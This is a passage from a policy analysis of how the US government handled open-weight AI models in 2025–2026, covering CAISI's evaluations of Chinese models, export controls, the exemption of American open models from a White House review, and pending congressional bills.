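The Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether leading Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers. NIST, which houses CAISI, described the center's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a response to the plan. NIST said CAISI was also tasked with assessing the capabilities of American and rival systems, the use of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security flaws and foreign influence that rivals' models might bring.

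These tasks are mostly about competition and about harm to the people who use a Chinese model, such as a company whose data leaks through a flawed one. Marginal risk is about harm that users do to others, as when a criminal downloads a model and uses it to attack a company.

Even so, CAISI produced some of the information NTIA had wanted. It estimated how far the most capable Chinese models, most of them open-weight, trailed the best closed ones, which is a measure of NTIA's "policymaking runway". DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind when CAISI tested it in April 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI had also tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and found it the most capable Chinese model at that time (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*).

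CAISI also tested how well the Chinese models resisted harmful requests. It thought GLM-5.2 might be harder to manipulate than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. But NIST (2026) noted that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards. The result therefore matters more to businesses that use the model than to people worried about criminal use.

Most of this testing came too late to affect a release. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model came out. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its developer published the weights, but the US government could not have forbidden a Chinese company to publish them.

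The work closest to the researchers' request began only at the end of the period, when NIST invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift. Evaluating uplift well would help officials estimate marginal risk. The center appears in the notice as CAISSI, apparently after another change of name.

### Export controls on closed models

The federal government restricted access to two advanced AI models in June 2026, but both were closed. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

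If Anthropic had already published the weights, a letter to the company would have achieved little. But customers who had built products on the two closed models lost access to those models without warning.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Export law covers sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners, but lawyers disputed whether a person who types a question into a hosted model receives an export. Khawam argued that export controls could still reduce the risks of open models if the government applied them at the right points in the supply chain.

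### The July campaign against bans

In July 2026 the debate turned to Chinese open models. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 by distillation, using a stronger model from Anthropic to improve its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), citing Axios, adds that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. A listing would have required American companies to get a licence to use those laboratories' models.

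Companies responded with a public campaign for open weights. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) appealed to the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and which the US military uses for critical work. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models and publishes open models, so it gains if more people use open models.

Anthropic sells closed models and had accused foreign developers of copying them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Instead, he wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. His main fear about China was that its government would use AI for military superiority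 or repression. Anthropic considered open release irrelevant to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army.

Amodei's request for equal testing is close to the September 2024 joint statement by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, who wanted the government to assess all models against existing technology. Little else in the campaign resembled the academic argument. A former White House adviser had attacked open weights on economic grounds. He claimed that they discourage investment in the most advanced models and would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as a public service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that he misunderstood how markets create value and that a mix of open and closed models would help defensive tools spread.

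The researchers' reasoning appeared more clearly in *Model Panic*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The institute accepted that open models carry risks, but asked whether restricting one provider "actually controls the capability" or only decides who can use it easily and who must look elsewhere. The concept of marginal risk is meant to answer that question, though the institute put it in its own words and used it in an argument about losing ground to China.

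### The August exemption

In June Trump had also signed an executive order that provided for testing the most powerful models before release. The administration discussed the details with AI companies on 4 August, by which time the ban on Fable was over. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework asks developers to submit closed American models that are among the best at hacking, but exempts open models made by American companies.

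The review is voluntary, but company executives said skipping it would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. The Journal's sources expected the review to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Journal described the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation.

Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework refers to marginal risk or to NTIA's report. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that its coverage was unclear.

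Saying that open models are less capable than closed ones does not justify the exemption, because the review already leaves out models that are not among the best at hacking. An open model well behind the leaders would therefore not be reviewed even without the exemption. The exemption matters only when an American open model reaches the highest level, and such a model would probably add the most risk, because closed models at that level have safeguards that their developers can maintain. NTIA wanted officials to decide which models needed testing before anyone published their weights, but the White House exempted the American models for which that advice mattered most.

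The administration may have taken this position because testing could delay American open models while Chinese developers, who do not have to submit theirs, went ahead. This concern about competition is reasonable, but it does not show that the models are safe.

A reply to the industry campaign, published in Tech Policy Press, agreed that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but objected to the exemption. It argued that developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, which is a standard of absolute rather than marginal risk. By contrast, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argued that open models are not inherently less secure and that rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models.

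### What remained of the monitoring plan

By December 2026 the government had carried out NTIA's monitoring plan unevenly.

| What NTIA recommended | What the government had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models for early warning | Partly: a voluntary review of the models best at hacking |
| Track how far open models trail closed ones | Yes: CAISI's comparisons, mainly of Chinese models |
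| Audit developers, by compulsion if appropriate | No general federal requirement |
| Keep a file on each risk, with indicators and thresholds | None published |
| Decide which models to test before their weights are public | Exempted American open models from the review |
| Act downstream of the model | Partly: the Take It Down Act |
| Encourage innovation with open models | Yes: the AI Action Plan |

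The government gathered some evidence but published no rule for acting on it. If CAISI finds that the best open model is four months behind in hacking, officials have no public threshold for judging whether that gap is too short.

The parts of the federal position that survived did not necessarily come from NTIA. The institute that became CAISI was already preparing to test models in 2024, and officials had their own reasons to study Chinese competitors.

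### Bans, licences and safe harbours

On 24 September, the day Trump received China's President Xi Jinping in Washington, Hedlin complained that policymakers were paying surprisingly little attention to what the government should do about open weights. He wanted the government to make developing safer American open models a national priority, because developers elsewhere would otherwise build on Chinese ones.

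China's own policy was becoming less certain. In July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cited a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their best models, including a ban on public release. Beijing announced draft export controls in October. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, took them as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open models. However, the draft exempted technology that was already public and offered simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

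If China did stop publishing its best models, a US restriction would become more effective because users could not simply switch to Chinese weights. NTIA had written that restrictions would depend largely on other countries' cooperation. But American open models would also become more valuable to countries that could no longer get Chinese ones. Officials concerned with risk could therefore favor restriction, while those concerned with influence abroad could favor open release.

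Much of the autumn debate was about legal design. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* noted that Chinese laboratories had become the world's default source of open models and, in response, proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers who meet set conditions. This would address the earlier warning by Bommasani and colleagues that liability could fall hardest on companies that publish weights. The protection would reward caution if developers had to test what people could do with an altered copy of their model, but without that condition it would mainly remove a reason to be cautious.

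In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thought it unclear whether weights are speech, but argued that any licensing system should include the protections that speech would receive. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asked what a ban would look like and whether a government could carry it out. NTIA had raised both problems in 2024, and neither is easier to solve now that Chinese companies publish most of the capable open models.

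By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for stronger regulation of the most advanced models, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
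- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

For open weights, it matters whether the power to block a model applies before publication, because an order to withdraw the model afterwards would come too late. If approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, covered open models, it would avoid this problem and reverse the August exemption. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would be a heavier burden on open developers if it extended to copies that others had altered. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, a delay several times longer than the latest estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

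*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2 December 2026) reported an appeal to lawmakers by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which stressed benefits to businesses across the economy, including lower AI costs. In 2024, BSA had told NTIA to consider specific policies only as it better understood marginal risk.

### Why publication stayed legal

Publishing model weights stayed legal by default, so the policy's survival is weak evidence for any theory of why it survived. The exceptions and threats that officials added are better evidence.

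In the summer of 2026 the administration exempted American open models from its review and threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. Competition with China explains that difference much better than marginal risk does. An official guided by marginal risk would treat a model the same way wherever it came from, since a criminal can download weights published in Beijing as easily as those published in California. The threats were also a response to alleged copying, which may harm Anthropic's business but does not by itself make Kimi K3 more dangerous than an equally capable model trained without copying.

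The timing supports the same conclusion. Open models were far better at hacking in August 2026 than in January 2025, and the researchers had said that their low estimate of the risk depended on assumptions that might stop being true. Yet officials attached fewer conditions to open release as the models improved, when one would expect officials who relied on that estimate to attach more. The Bureau of Industry and Security had exempted open weights "for now" and promised to keep watching, whereas the White House exempted American ones from the review designed for the most dangerous abilities.

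Some of the researchers' reasoning lasted. Supporters of open weights still ask what a restriction would achieve if people can get the same ability elsewhere, and CAISI compares open models with closed ones. But politicians can make the same argument without any research on marginal risk, by pointing to the spread of Chinese models and saying that if Americans cannot publish, users will download from China.
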